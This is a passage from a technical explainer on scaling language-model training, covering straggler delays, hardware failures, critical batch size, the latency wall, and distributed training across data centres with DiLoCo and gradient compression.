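| *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* | 384 to 12,288 tiles | Grows with the cluster | About 90% |
| Fan and colleagues | 4,096 to 12,288 | Grows with the cluster | 98% |
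| Fan and colleagues | 6,144 to 12,288 | Fixed | 92% |

Nvidia's figures look best partly because they cover only a doubling or tripling of the cluster's size. Software also makes a large difference. When Fan and colleagues went from 256 to 1,024 chips with the shortened DeepSeek model, their method kept 98% of its speed per chip, while an older Nvidia program kept 79%. The older program waited for all the weights of a block of layers before starting its backward pass, whereas the new one waited only for the weights of the next multiplication.

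Smaller projects can scale well too. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that utilisation for a model with 7 billion weights fell only from 53% to 46% when its developers moved from 4 to 64 computers with A100 chips.

### One slow chip delays the rest

An all-reduce cannot finish until the slowest chip has contributed its numbers. If each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being slow in a given step, and these chances are independent, 10,000 chips will get through a step without delay 37% of the time. With 100,000 chips, this happens only 0.005% of the time.

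When training combines tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, a slow chip delays its tensor group, which delays the later stages of its pipeline, and all the other copies of the model then wait for that pipeline's gradients. *TRANSIT* (2026) describes a job on 64 H100s in 16 computers, where cutting one computer's network speed to a quarter halved the speed of the whole job.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs. They recorded how long the operations took, then simulated each job as if comparable operations had all taken the same time. By this measure, slow workers had made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower.

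Training jobs slowed down when some pipeline stages had more work than others, some micro-batches contained longer texts, or a program paused to clear unused data from memory. Faulty machines were rarely the cause. Larger jobs did not slow down more than smaller ones.

Other clusters have more trouble with hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which slow components affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by an average of about 35%. ByteDance's cluster had spare network capacity to prevent congestion, which may explain part of the difference.

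### Failures

A chip that stops completely usually stops the whole job. The operators then replace the computer, restart the program and load the most recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on only 480 GPUs that had hardware problems almost every week.

If a part lasts $t$ hours on average and a job depends on $n$ of them, the first failure comes after about $t/n$ hours. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that if network links each last five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have a link fail within half an hour.

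Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 419 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributes 78% of them to hardware. Automatic recovery still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time.

On about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and training was productive 95 to 97% of the time. For 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting at that scale takes about 10 minutes, partly because setting up the connections between GPUs takes over three minutes. That would leave 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

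Their solution is to restart only the affected copy of the model. In a test with 12 copies, each on 8,192 GPUs, they deliberately stopped one. Stopping and later rejoining held up the other copies for about three minutes in total. For the other seven minutes of the repair, 11 of the 12 copies could keep working, so the productive share would be

$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

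This improvement depends heavily on the 18-minute estimate. With eight GPUs per server, the failure rate measured on 32,000 GPUs would imply a failure about every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Ordinary restarts would then leave 80% of the time for training, and the new method would raise that to about 93%.

While a copy of the model is missing, each gradient step uses less data. Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect on much smaller models, using 256 GPUs, and found temporary fluctuations but no clear difference in final quality. They lacked the resources to repeat the comparison at full scale.

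## Why training steps must follow one another, and how far training can grow

Each gradient step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so training is a nonlinear recurrence whose state is the complete set of weights. The guess-and-correct method for such recurrences is impractical here because it works best with small states, and the weights number in the billions.

The four ways of dividing training among chips all split the work within a single step. To keep many more chips busy, engineers have to put more work into each step, mainly by using a larger batch. When batches are small, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps. If that were true at every batch size, having to run the steps in order would hardly limit how much faster training could get.

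### What a larger batch saves

A batch gives only an estimate of the gradient, since another sample of text would give slightly different slopes. Averaging over more tokens reduces this noise. While the estimate is very noisy, doubling the batch lets the program take a step about twice as long. Once the estimate is accurate, extra tokens barely improve it. The program can't keep lengthening its steps either, because the slopes change as the weights move.

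In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues described this with a pair of formulas. For a given target error, let $S_{\min}$ be the smallest number of steps that can reach it, however large the batch, and $E_{\min}$ the smallest amount of data that can reach it, however many steps that takes. With batch size $B$,

$$\text{steps} = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad \text{data} = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

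Here $B_{\text{crit}} = E_{\min}/S_{\min}$ is the critical batch size.

| Batch size | Steps | Data |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | $11\,S_{\min}$ | $1.1\,E_{\min}$ |
| Critical | $2\,S_{\min}$ | $2\,E_{\min}$ |
| 10 times critical | $1.1\,S_{\min}$ | $11\,E_{\min}$ |
| 100 times critical | $1.01\,S_{\min}$ | $101\,E_{\min}$ |

Increasing the batch size to ten times the critical size cuts the number of steps by 45% but takes 5.5 times as much data, and so 5.5 times as much arithmetic. Ten times as many chips, all as busy as before, would finish in 55% of the time.

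The critical batch size grows during a run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain that as a model gets closer to the true pattern of the text, the two become harder to tell apart, so it takes more samples to find out which way to move the weights. A run can therefore begin with small batches and enlarge them later. The developers of OLMo, an open language model, did this and needed 43% fewer gradient steps.

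### How the critical batch size grows with data

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. At each batch size, they counted the steps a model needed to reach a target error on text outside its training data. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which a model needs 20% more steps than it would under perfect scaling.

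When the model and the data grew together, the critical batch size rose as the 0.47 power of their size. Further runs showed that the data caused most of this increase. With the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, the fitted law predicts that a model with eight times as many weights has a critical batch size only 20% larger. When a model with 302 million weights trained on increasing amounts of data, its critical batch size grew about as fast as when the model and the data grew together.

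Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, reached a similar result by a different method. For each batch size, they trained models on several amounts of text, fitted a curve to the errors and used it to estimate how much data the model would need to reach a given error. The critical batch size grew as the 0.46 power of the amount of data in their smaller runs, and as roughly the 0.5 power when they included the larger ones. The two groups used different texts, model designs and training schedules, which makes the agreement more convincing.

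But their absolute values are not comparable. Bergsma and colleagues kept the 2018 definition, under which a run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum data. On the 2018 curve, a run at a fifth of that batch size needs 20% more data than the minimum.

Sources give two different formulas for the critical batch size that Zhang and colleagues measured. For $D$ training tokens, Epoch AI gives it as $17.75\,D^{0.47}$ tokens, while Bergsma and colleagues give $22.91\,D^{0.47}$. The coefficients probably come from different experiments. Bergsma and colleagues attribute theirs to the model with 302 million weights. The lower one matches the runs in which model and data grew together, for which Zhang and colleagues give $93.2\,N^{0.47}$, with $N$ in millions of weights and the batch in passages of 512 tokens. At 20 training tokens per weight, this converts to about $17.7\,D^{0.47}$ tokens.

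Developers may stay well below either value. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes reducing the higher value by 20% and rounding down to a power of two. For 152 billion tokens, the law gives 4.1 million tokens per batch, which this procedure reduces to 2.1 million.

The 2018 formulas imply that the smallest possible batch needs the least data, but Bergsma and colleagues found that very small batches did worse than moderate ones. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a law in which the best batch size can be larger than the minimum. In its experiments too, the number of steps needed to reach a target error hardly changed with model size but changed considerably with the number of training tokens.

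Because the exponent is well below 1, the batch grows more slowly than the data, so the number of steps keeps rising. The table uses the lower coefficient and includes the extra 20% of steps.

| Training tokens | Critical batch size (tokens) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.9 million | 13,500 |
| 1 trillion | 7.7 million | 155,000 |
| 100 trillion | 67 million | 1.8 million |

A hundred times as much data allows a batch about nine times as large but still requires over 11 times as many steps. The last two rows are extrapolations, since the largest runs by Zhang and colleagues used only about 24 billion tokens.

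### The latency wall

When more steps must fit into the same period, each step has to get shorter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the point at which delays alone make this impossible, even with unlimited chips. They call this point the latency wall.

Suppose a model has $L$ layers, each with two multiplications of large tables of numbers. A gradient step goes through the layers forwards and then backwards, so it does $4L$ multiplications one after another. Each takes at least $t_L$, because the chip has to start the multiplication and then exchange results with other chips. A step therefore takes at least $4Lt_L$.

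The number of steps depends on the amount of data. According to the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 language model, developers get the most from a given amount of arithmetic if they train on about 20 tokens per weight. A model with $N$ weights then needs $20N/B$ steps. If all of them have to fit into a training time $t_{\text{train}}$,

$$4Lt_L \cdot \frac{20N}{B} \leq t_{\text{train}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \leq \frac{t_{\text{train}}\,B}{80\,L\,t_L}$$

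Epoch AI works this out for a delay of 9 microseconds, 120 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and three months of training.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible step | 4 × 120 × 9 µs | 4.3 ms |
| Steps in three months | 7.9 million s ÷ 4.3 ms | 1.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.8 billion × 4 million | $7.3 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Weights | Tokens ÷ 20 | 365 trillion |
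| Arithmetic | 6 × weights × tokens | $1.6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP |

Epoch AI rounds these to 400 trillion weights and $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP.

The 9 microseconds are a rough estimate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed small multiplications on an A100, the predecessor of Nvidia's H100, and could not get below 4.5 microseconds with standard software. They doubled this to allow for the network, assuming that an exchange takes no longer among many chips than among a few. Since arithmetic grows with the square of the number of weights, halving the delay would quadruple the limit.

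Delays of this size hardly affect training today. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a single multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B took about a millisecond, over a hundred times longer than the assumed delay.

### Where utilisation starts to fall

Long before training runs are large enough to hit the latency wall, their chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs of different sizes and searched for the fastest way to divide each one among the chips. They set the limit at the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what one chip can sustain on its own. For ordinary models on H100s, that limit is about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP (rounded to $10^{28}$ in their abstract), enough to train a model with roughly 15 trillion weights.

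A developer with enough money can go past this limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a typical case in which utilisation falls with the cube root of the number of chips. Eight times as many chips would then run at half the utilisation and still do four times as much work per second. At the latency wall, extra chips would not increase the work done per second.

The A100 has a higher limit, about $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, even though the H100 is much faster. The reason lies in the smallest piece of a multiplication that keeps a computer with eight GPUs fully busy, which is a square block of weights and a number of tokens that pass through it.

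Like wider layers, a larger block needs less communication relative to its arithmetic, so the network determines the minimum block size. The memory determines the number of tokens, because the computer has to do enough arithmetic each time it reads and updates its stored gradients. The table uses the specifications that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list, and the time in the second-to-last row follows from them.

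| Computer with eight GPUs | A100 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-and-add operations per second | 1,250 trillion | 3,960 trillion | 3.2 |
| Numbers received over the network per second | 100 billion | 200 billion | 2.0 |
| Numbers read from memory per second | 3.1 trillion | 6.7 trillion | 2.2 |
| Side of the smallest efficient block | 16,700 | 26,400 | 1.6 |
| Tokens per piece | 401 | 591 | 1.5 |
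| Time per piece | 89 µs | 104 µs | 1.2 |
| Largest efficient run (FLOP) | $3 \times 10^{28}$ | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | 0.7 |

The H100 computer does arithmetic 3.2 times as fast, but its smallest efficient piece of work contains 3.7 times as much arithmetic, so each piece takes longer. Many pieces have to run one after another, layer by layer and step by step, so fewer of them fit into three months. For training runs well below the limit, the H100 is still about three times as fast.

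The same reasoning explains the gap between the two limits, $2 \times 10^{28}$ and $2 \times 10^{31}$. A piece on the H100 computer takes almost 12 times as long as the 9-microsecond delay, and squaring this ratio gives a factor of about 130. Arranging the pipeline for speed rather than for full use of the chips adds another factor of nine. Multiplied together, the two factors come to roughly 1,000, which is the ratio between the limits.

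A faster network removes the H100's disadvantage. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also considered H100 computers joined by links with 4.5 times the bandwidth. The blocks can then be so small that the weights fit into the chips' fastest memory, and delays rather than bandwidth set the limit, at about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. The figure of $2 \times 10^{28}$ therefore applies to groups of eight GPUs on an ordinary network. Newer groups of 72 GPUs should raise the limit by an amount that depends on the links between those groups.

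### Which assumptions matter most

Both limits depend on the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. The basic calculation holds this ratio constant, although developers increase both as models grow. In the models behind the Chinchilla rule, the number of layers grew roughly as the 0.27 power of the number of weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that batch size grows as the one-sixth power of training arithmetic. Between a run of $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and one of $2 \times 10^{31}$, batch size would then grow 20-fold and the number of layers 11-fold, so these increases would largely cancel out.

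If they do not cancel, the limits move a long way. Suppose the ratio of batch size to depth grows as the power $\alpha$ of training arithmetic, starting from a run of $T_0 = 3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP with 4 million tokens per batch and 100 layers. The latency wall is then at

$$T_{\text{wall}} = T_0\left(\frac{2 \times 10^{31}}{T_0}\right)^{1/(1-2\alpha)}$$

Under the Chinchilla rule, the data $D$ grow as the square root of the arithmetic $T$. A batch size that grows as $D^{0.47}$ therefore grows as $T^{0.235}$, while the depth grows as $T^{0.135}$. This gives $\alpha = 0.1$ and puts the wall at about $2 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP. The other limits in the table come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph and from Epoch AI.

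| Growth of the batch size | Utilisation falls from | Latency wall |
|---|---|---|
| In step with depth | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | $2 \times 10^{31}$ |
| $T^{1/6}$, the standard assumption | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | $7 \times 10^{31}$ |
| $T^{0.235}$, from Zhang and colleagues | $3 \times 10^{30}$ | $2 \times 10^{33}$ |
| $T^{0.327}$, from the Chinese company DeepSeek | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | $3 \times 10^{36}$ |

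The third row has the best support, because two groups measured nearly the same exponent. DeepSeek's formula describes good batch sizes rather than critical ones, and Bergsma and colleagues found that the amount of training data predicts both kinds of batch size better than total arithmetic does. But nobody knows whether the third row's exponent holds all the way to the wall, where a run would use about $8 \times 10^{16}$ tokens, more than a million times as many as the largest runs by Zhang and colleagues.

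Better training methods could also raise the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph mention optimisers that use the curvature of the error as well as its slope, but doubt that these will ever be practical for the largest models. In a method called DiLoCo, groups of chips take many steps separately before combining their weights, which relaxes the assumption that all chips wait for each other at every step.

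Shallower models would help too. If the depth stayed at 100 layers while the batch grew as $T^{1/6}$, then by the formula the wall would be at about $2 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a model from 151 million weights to 604 million, either by doubling its width or by making it four times as deep. Larger batches saved the same share of steps in both cases, so wide models benefit from them as much as deep ones do. But Epoch AI found little research on how much quality a very large model would lose if it were much shallower than usual.

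Developers could also reduce the number of steps by training on fewer than 20 tokens per weight, but the model would be worse than one that made the best use of the same amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI therefore considers this an unlikely way past the wall. Many developers do the opposite and train small models on far more data, because such models are cheaper to run. Bergsma and colleagues found that this can even save time with large batches, since more data raises the critical batch size. In their tests, a model with 266 million weights and 80 tokens per weight needed less time and less arithmetic than one with 610 million weights and 20 tokens per weight. But they assumed that a smaller model takes proportionally less time per step, which would not be true at the latency wall unless the model also had fewer layers.

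The three-month duration is a choice, and doubling it to six months would quadruple both limits. According to Epoch AI, runs rarely last longer than that because the hardware and methods would be out of date by the end.

For hardware, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tested how far individual improvements would move the point where utilisation falls.

| Hardware | Ordinary models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
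|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | $7 \times 10^{28}$ |
| All delays cut to a tenth | $1 \times 10^{29}$ | $7 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Fast links between all chips | $4 \times 10^{29}$ | $7 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Both | $5 \times 10^{31}$ | $1 \times 10^{32}$ |

Either improvement alone gains a factor of at most 20, while both together gain more than a thousand. The researchers think a tenfold cut in delays is about the most that anything like current technology could achieve. Epoch AI adds that latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant property of these chips since 2017.

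The simulations leave out failed chips and assume that work is spread evenly among experts. Both simplifications make the limits look higher than they would be in practice.

### How close actual training runs are

In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run had used about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and that the largest runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. It expected them to reach $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in around three years, but a 400-fold increase takes about four years at that rate. If the trend has continued, the largest runs in late 2026 use roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP, one-twentieth of the lowest estimate for the H100.

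At the reported 450 trillion FLOP/s per chip, a cluster the size of the one Meta used for its run on 98,000 H100s would do about $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in three months. Reaching $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in the same time would take more than five million H100s at that speed.

Money may run out before training reaches the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of $10^{30}$ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the H100 rental prices of September 2024. At the same rate, $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP would cost over 20 billion dollars and $2 \times 10^{31}$ over 20 trillion. Chips with cheaper arithmetic would lower these amounts, but if their networks did not improve as much, they would also lower the efficient limit, as happened between the A100 and the H100.

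### Waiting for the longest answer

In the training described so far, the text for each batch exists before the step begins. After this first stage, developers use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, and here the model writes the text itself. It answers a set of problems, a program scores the answers, and a gradient step makes the better answers more likely. The next set of answers should come from the updated model.

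A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so a training step that needs many answers has to wait for the longest one. Suppose the chips write 1,000 answers at once for each step, each at 50 tokens per second, and the average answer has 4,000 tokens while the longest has 40,000. At that speed, the average answer is ready after 80 seconds, but the step takes at least 800 seconds, and 2,000 such steps take at least 18 days. Most of the capacity for writing answers is idle for most of that time. The last answers may speed up a little as the others finish, because the chips have less to do. More chips could write more answers per step but would not finish the longest one much sooner.

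Developers can set a maximum length, but this may cut off the answers to the hardest problems. Asynchronous training avoids much of the waiting. One group of chips generates answers continuously, while another takes a gradient step whenever it has enough finished answers and then sends out the new weights. If the system allows eight updates while the model generates one answer, an answer that takes 800 seconds holds up training by only 100 seconds per update.

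The drawback is that some answers come from older weights, so the gradient does not quite fit the current model. A training program can partly correct for this by giving more weight to answers that the current model is more likely to write than the older one was. The correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ too much, so developers usually limit how old an answer may be. Short answers also finish first, so a program that trains on whatever is ready may use too many of them early on.

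Eight updates based on answers generated with the same old weights are also somewhat like one update with a larger batch. Allowing older answers makes each step faster, but if the answers are too old, training will probably need more steps.

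## Training one model in distant data centres

A company that wants to train a larger model may have the money for more chips but not enough electricity at one site to run them. It can then spread the training run over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two approaches that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a few large data centres. In decentralised training, many contributors lend machines over the ordinary internet, with little or no central control. Companies already use distributed training. According to the paper, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained across multiple sites, though the distances between the sites are not public.

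The delay between machines is tens of milliseconds in both cases, but the bandwidth can differ by a factor of a hundred million.

### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run that needs 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. Epoch AI picked 23 gas power stations in the eastern half of the country, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre near each one, with a 4,800 km ring of dedicated fibre connecting them. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs in total, which could do $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation.

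The design uses only data parallelism between sites, with one all-reduce per gradient step. Exchanges that happen more often stay inside a site. Whether this works depends on how long the all-reduce between sites takes compared with one step.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Computing time per step | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 s |
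| Signal delay | 4,800 km × 5 µs per km | 24 ms |
| Sending the gradients | 72 trillion weights × 16 bits ÷ 6 quadrillion bits per second | 190 ms |
| Whole exchange | 24 ms + 190 ms | about 220 ms |

The exchange takes less than 5% as long as the computing, so it adds at most five days to the run. The partial sums travel around the ring in both directions at once and meet halfway, so the sites wait only as long as one trip takes. Switches add 28 microseconds per site, or less than a millisecond for the whole ring.

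Tensor parallelism would be too slow over the same distance. The 40-layer model in the earlier examples needs 160 all-reduces per step, one after another, and at 24 milliseconds each they would add 3.8 seconds of latency to the step.

Six quadrillion bits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, but a network that fast would cost far less than the data centres it connects. Epoch AI puts the network at 410 million dollars, with 290 million for fibre and 120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about 90 billion dollars and the racks of chips about 150 billion.

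The most doubtful assumption is the batch size. Epoch AI got 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating the results of Bergsma and colleagues, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. A batch of the critical size also wastes a lot of data. A batch one-fifth as large would waste much less, but each step would then take about one second, and the exchange would add 23% to that time instead of 5%. With DeepSeek-V3's batch size, the exchange would take almost as long as the computing. The sites could hide part of this delay by overlapping the exchange with the backward pass. Epoch AI did not include this overlap in its 5% estimate.

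Epoch AI also assumes that coordination inside each site will work. This is a large assumption because the run is more than twice the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect H100 clusters on an ordinary network to lose efficiency, though the design uses newer chips in groups of 72, which should help.

Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, because long links can fail and interstate cables need permits. It expects them to spread a training run across sites only when they can't get enough power in one place.

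### The same exchange over the internet

A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second (60 Mbps). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes an estimate of what ordinary data parallelism would involve at that speed for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Its 14.8 trillion training tokens, in batches of 63 million, make about 235,000 gradient steps. In each step, a machine has to pass on two numbers of 32 bits for every weight:

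$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^9 \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^6 \text{ bits per second}} \approx 716{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

Eight days for each of 235,000 steps comes to about 5,000 years.

The exchanges take so long almost entirely because of the amount of data. Distance adds little, since a delay of 100 milliseconds per step would add up to less than seven hours over the whole run. To get the exchanges down to 100 days in total, developers would have to cut the amount of data about 20,000-fold. They can do so by exchanging less often and sending fewer bits each time.

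### DiLoCo: exchanging less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the procedure:

1. All sites start from the same weights. Each takes a fixed number of gradient steps, say 30, on its own share of the data without contacting the others.
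2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared starting weights.
3. An all-reduce averages these differences across the sites.
4. The program treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared starting weights. This is the outer update. Every site then continues from the result.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 at each of four sites, and after 30 local steps its values are 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.96. The differences from the starting value are 0.10, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.04, which average 0.08. Simply subtracting that average from 1.00 would give 0.92, the average of the four sites' values.

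DiLoCo normally uses momentum instead, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference, $v$ the accumulated movement and $\eta$ the outer learning rate, then

$$v_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,v_{\text{old}} + \bar\Delta, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,(\bar\Delta + 0.9\,v_{\text{new}})$$

With $\eta = 0.6$ and no earlier movement, the weight falls from 1.00 to about 0.91. If the average difference is 0.08 again in the next round, the weight moves more, by 0.13, because the differences in both rounds have the same direction.

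According to Epoch AI, the original experiments used up to 500 local steps per exchange with only a small loss of quality. Exchanging once every 500 steps divides the traffic by 500.

### Gradient compression: sending fewer bits

Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both lose information, so programs often keep what they failed to send and add it to the next message. Suppose a program can send only whole numbers and the true value is 0.4 each time. It first sends 0 and keeps 0.4. The next time it has 0.8, so it sends 1 and keeps −0.2. Over many rounds, the total sent is close to the true total.

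The numbers can get only so coarse before the model's error rises sharply. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) compressed the differences sent between sites while training a model with 2 billion weights. Cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but cutting it to 2 bits raised the error by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%.

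Applied to the 5,000-year example, the savings multiply. The calculation below covers only the time spent sending.

| Method | Total sending time |
|---|---|
| Exchange after every step, 32 bits | 5,300 years |
| Exchange after every 500 steps | 11 years |
| The same with 4 bits per number | 16 months |
| The same, sending only a quarter of the numbers | 4 months |

By these calculations, such a training run is just about possible. But Epoch AI acknowledges that many of these methods have not been tested at large scale, let alone in combination. Each participant would also have to hold the whole model, which takes almost 11 terabytes at 16 bytes per weight, so the training could not run on home computers.

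A pipeline avoids the memory problem because each machine holds only a few layers. The company Pluralis Research has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, compressing the results that pass between stages by up to a factor of 100.

### Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo

Ordinary DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak. Each site trains for hundreds of steps without communicating, then has to send a number for every weight at once, and all the sites wait until the exchange is finished.

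Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With 24 fragments and one exchange per step, each fragment is exchanged every 24 steps, and the traffic is steady. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the result arrives a few steps later, each site merges it with its own values. If a step takes a second and the program allows two steps for the exchange, a delay of 24 milliseconds has little effect.

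The merged values are slightly out of date, however, because each site has kept training in the meantime. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving up exact agreement between sites. Each site starts its next round from its own latest weights while the averaging continues in the background. If the sites also average in random pairs before each outer update, a failed link only makes their weights agree a little less closely, whereas in an ordinary all-reduce it can stop the exchange for every site.

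Streaming DiLoCo still synchronises the sites, so the slowest one limits the speed of the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo lets each group of chips, or learner, train at its own speed and send fragments to a central program on ordinary processors. The central program does an outer update as soon as it has received fragments from a minimum number of learners, and it gives more influence to those that have processed more data. A learner that has been disconnected for a long time copies its state from another one and rejoins.

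Not waiting at all is a bad idea. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-weight model on eight learners, using two generations of Google's chips that run at different speeds, and tried three rules for the central program.

| Rule | Share of time spent training | Average score, text tests | Average score, image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
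| Wait for one, then a short grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Under the second rule, most updates contained the work of a single learner. The grace period lets other learners join an update while the chips are busy anyway, so it adds no training time.

### The April 2026 results

Three results from April 2026 need keeping apart, since only some of the figures come from real training.

The bandwidth figures come from a simulation. To train a model with 5 billion weights across eight data centres, with one-second steps and chips busy 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism would need 198 gigabits per second (Gbps). Decoupled DiLoCo would need 0.84 Gbps, or 3.3 Gbps without 4-bit compression. Sending one fragment per step accounts for a factor of 24 in the 236-fold difference, and compression for a factor of about 4. The remaining factor of about 2.5 presumably comes from having more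 time for each exchange.

The failure rates are simulated too. Douillard and colleagues assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so some chip fails every 26 seconds. Eight learners would then spend 88% of their capacity on useful training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post announcing the work, compares this with 27% for data parallelism, but that figure is for a version that cannot continue with fewer chips after a failure. A version that can would reach 58%, which seems the fairer comparison.

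In an actual long-distance run, the team trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training went at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data centre. Douillard describes the run as more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The research paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company would reserve extra bandwidth for a large project and nobody had done so for the conventional run. Epoch AI's 10 GW design shows how a company might do this.

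### The cost in quality

Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights with both methods, searching for the best settings at each size. For models with 4 and 10 billion weights, they used settings predicted from the smaller models. The DiLoCo runs exchanged data every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's error was than that of ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of data.

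| Weights | 1 copy of the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.22% | −0.18% | +0.18% | not trained |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | not trained |

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo can match or beat data parallelism, and that it improves with model size. Epoch AI cites the same experiments for a much less favourable finding, that going from one node to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute.

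Both readings are defensible because they rest on different comparisons. The wins over data parallelism are for one or two copies of the model, while Epoch AI's figure is for eight. The baselines also differ. Even with one copy, which has nothing to exchange, DiLoCo does better than ordinary training because it applies extra momentum every 30 steps. A single data centre could do the same, so it makes sense to measure the penalty for spreading the work by comparing eight copies with one copy of DiLoCo, as Epoch AI does. This makes the penalty look larger than a comparison with ordinary training would.

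Small differences in error also correspond to large differences in compute. In these experiments, the error of models trained with data parallelism was proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.095, and the arithmetic grew with the square of the number of weights. Lowering the error by 1% therefore takes about 23% more arithmetic. By this conversion, eight copies need about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as one copy to reach the same error at 550 million weights, but only about 1.35 times as much at 2.4 billion. Compared with ordinary data parallelism, they need 1.25 times as much at 2.4 billion weights.

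It is unclear how much further the penalty shrinks as models grow. With four copies, it was no smaller at 10 billion weights than at 2.4 billion, although the larger model's settings were predictions. Using more nodes may increase the penalty. Epoch AI's naive extrapolation from eight nodes to 10,000 gives a factor of six, but that is a very large jump.

The penalty arises partly because the sites' differences point in almost unrelated directions and so partly cancel when the program averages them. The average of 16 such differences is a quarter as long as each one. Douillard and colleagues therefore average the lengths and the directions separately. With 16 learners, this raised the average score of a model with 2 billion weights from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests.

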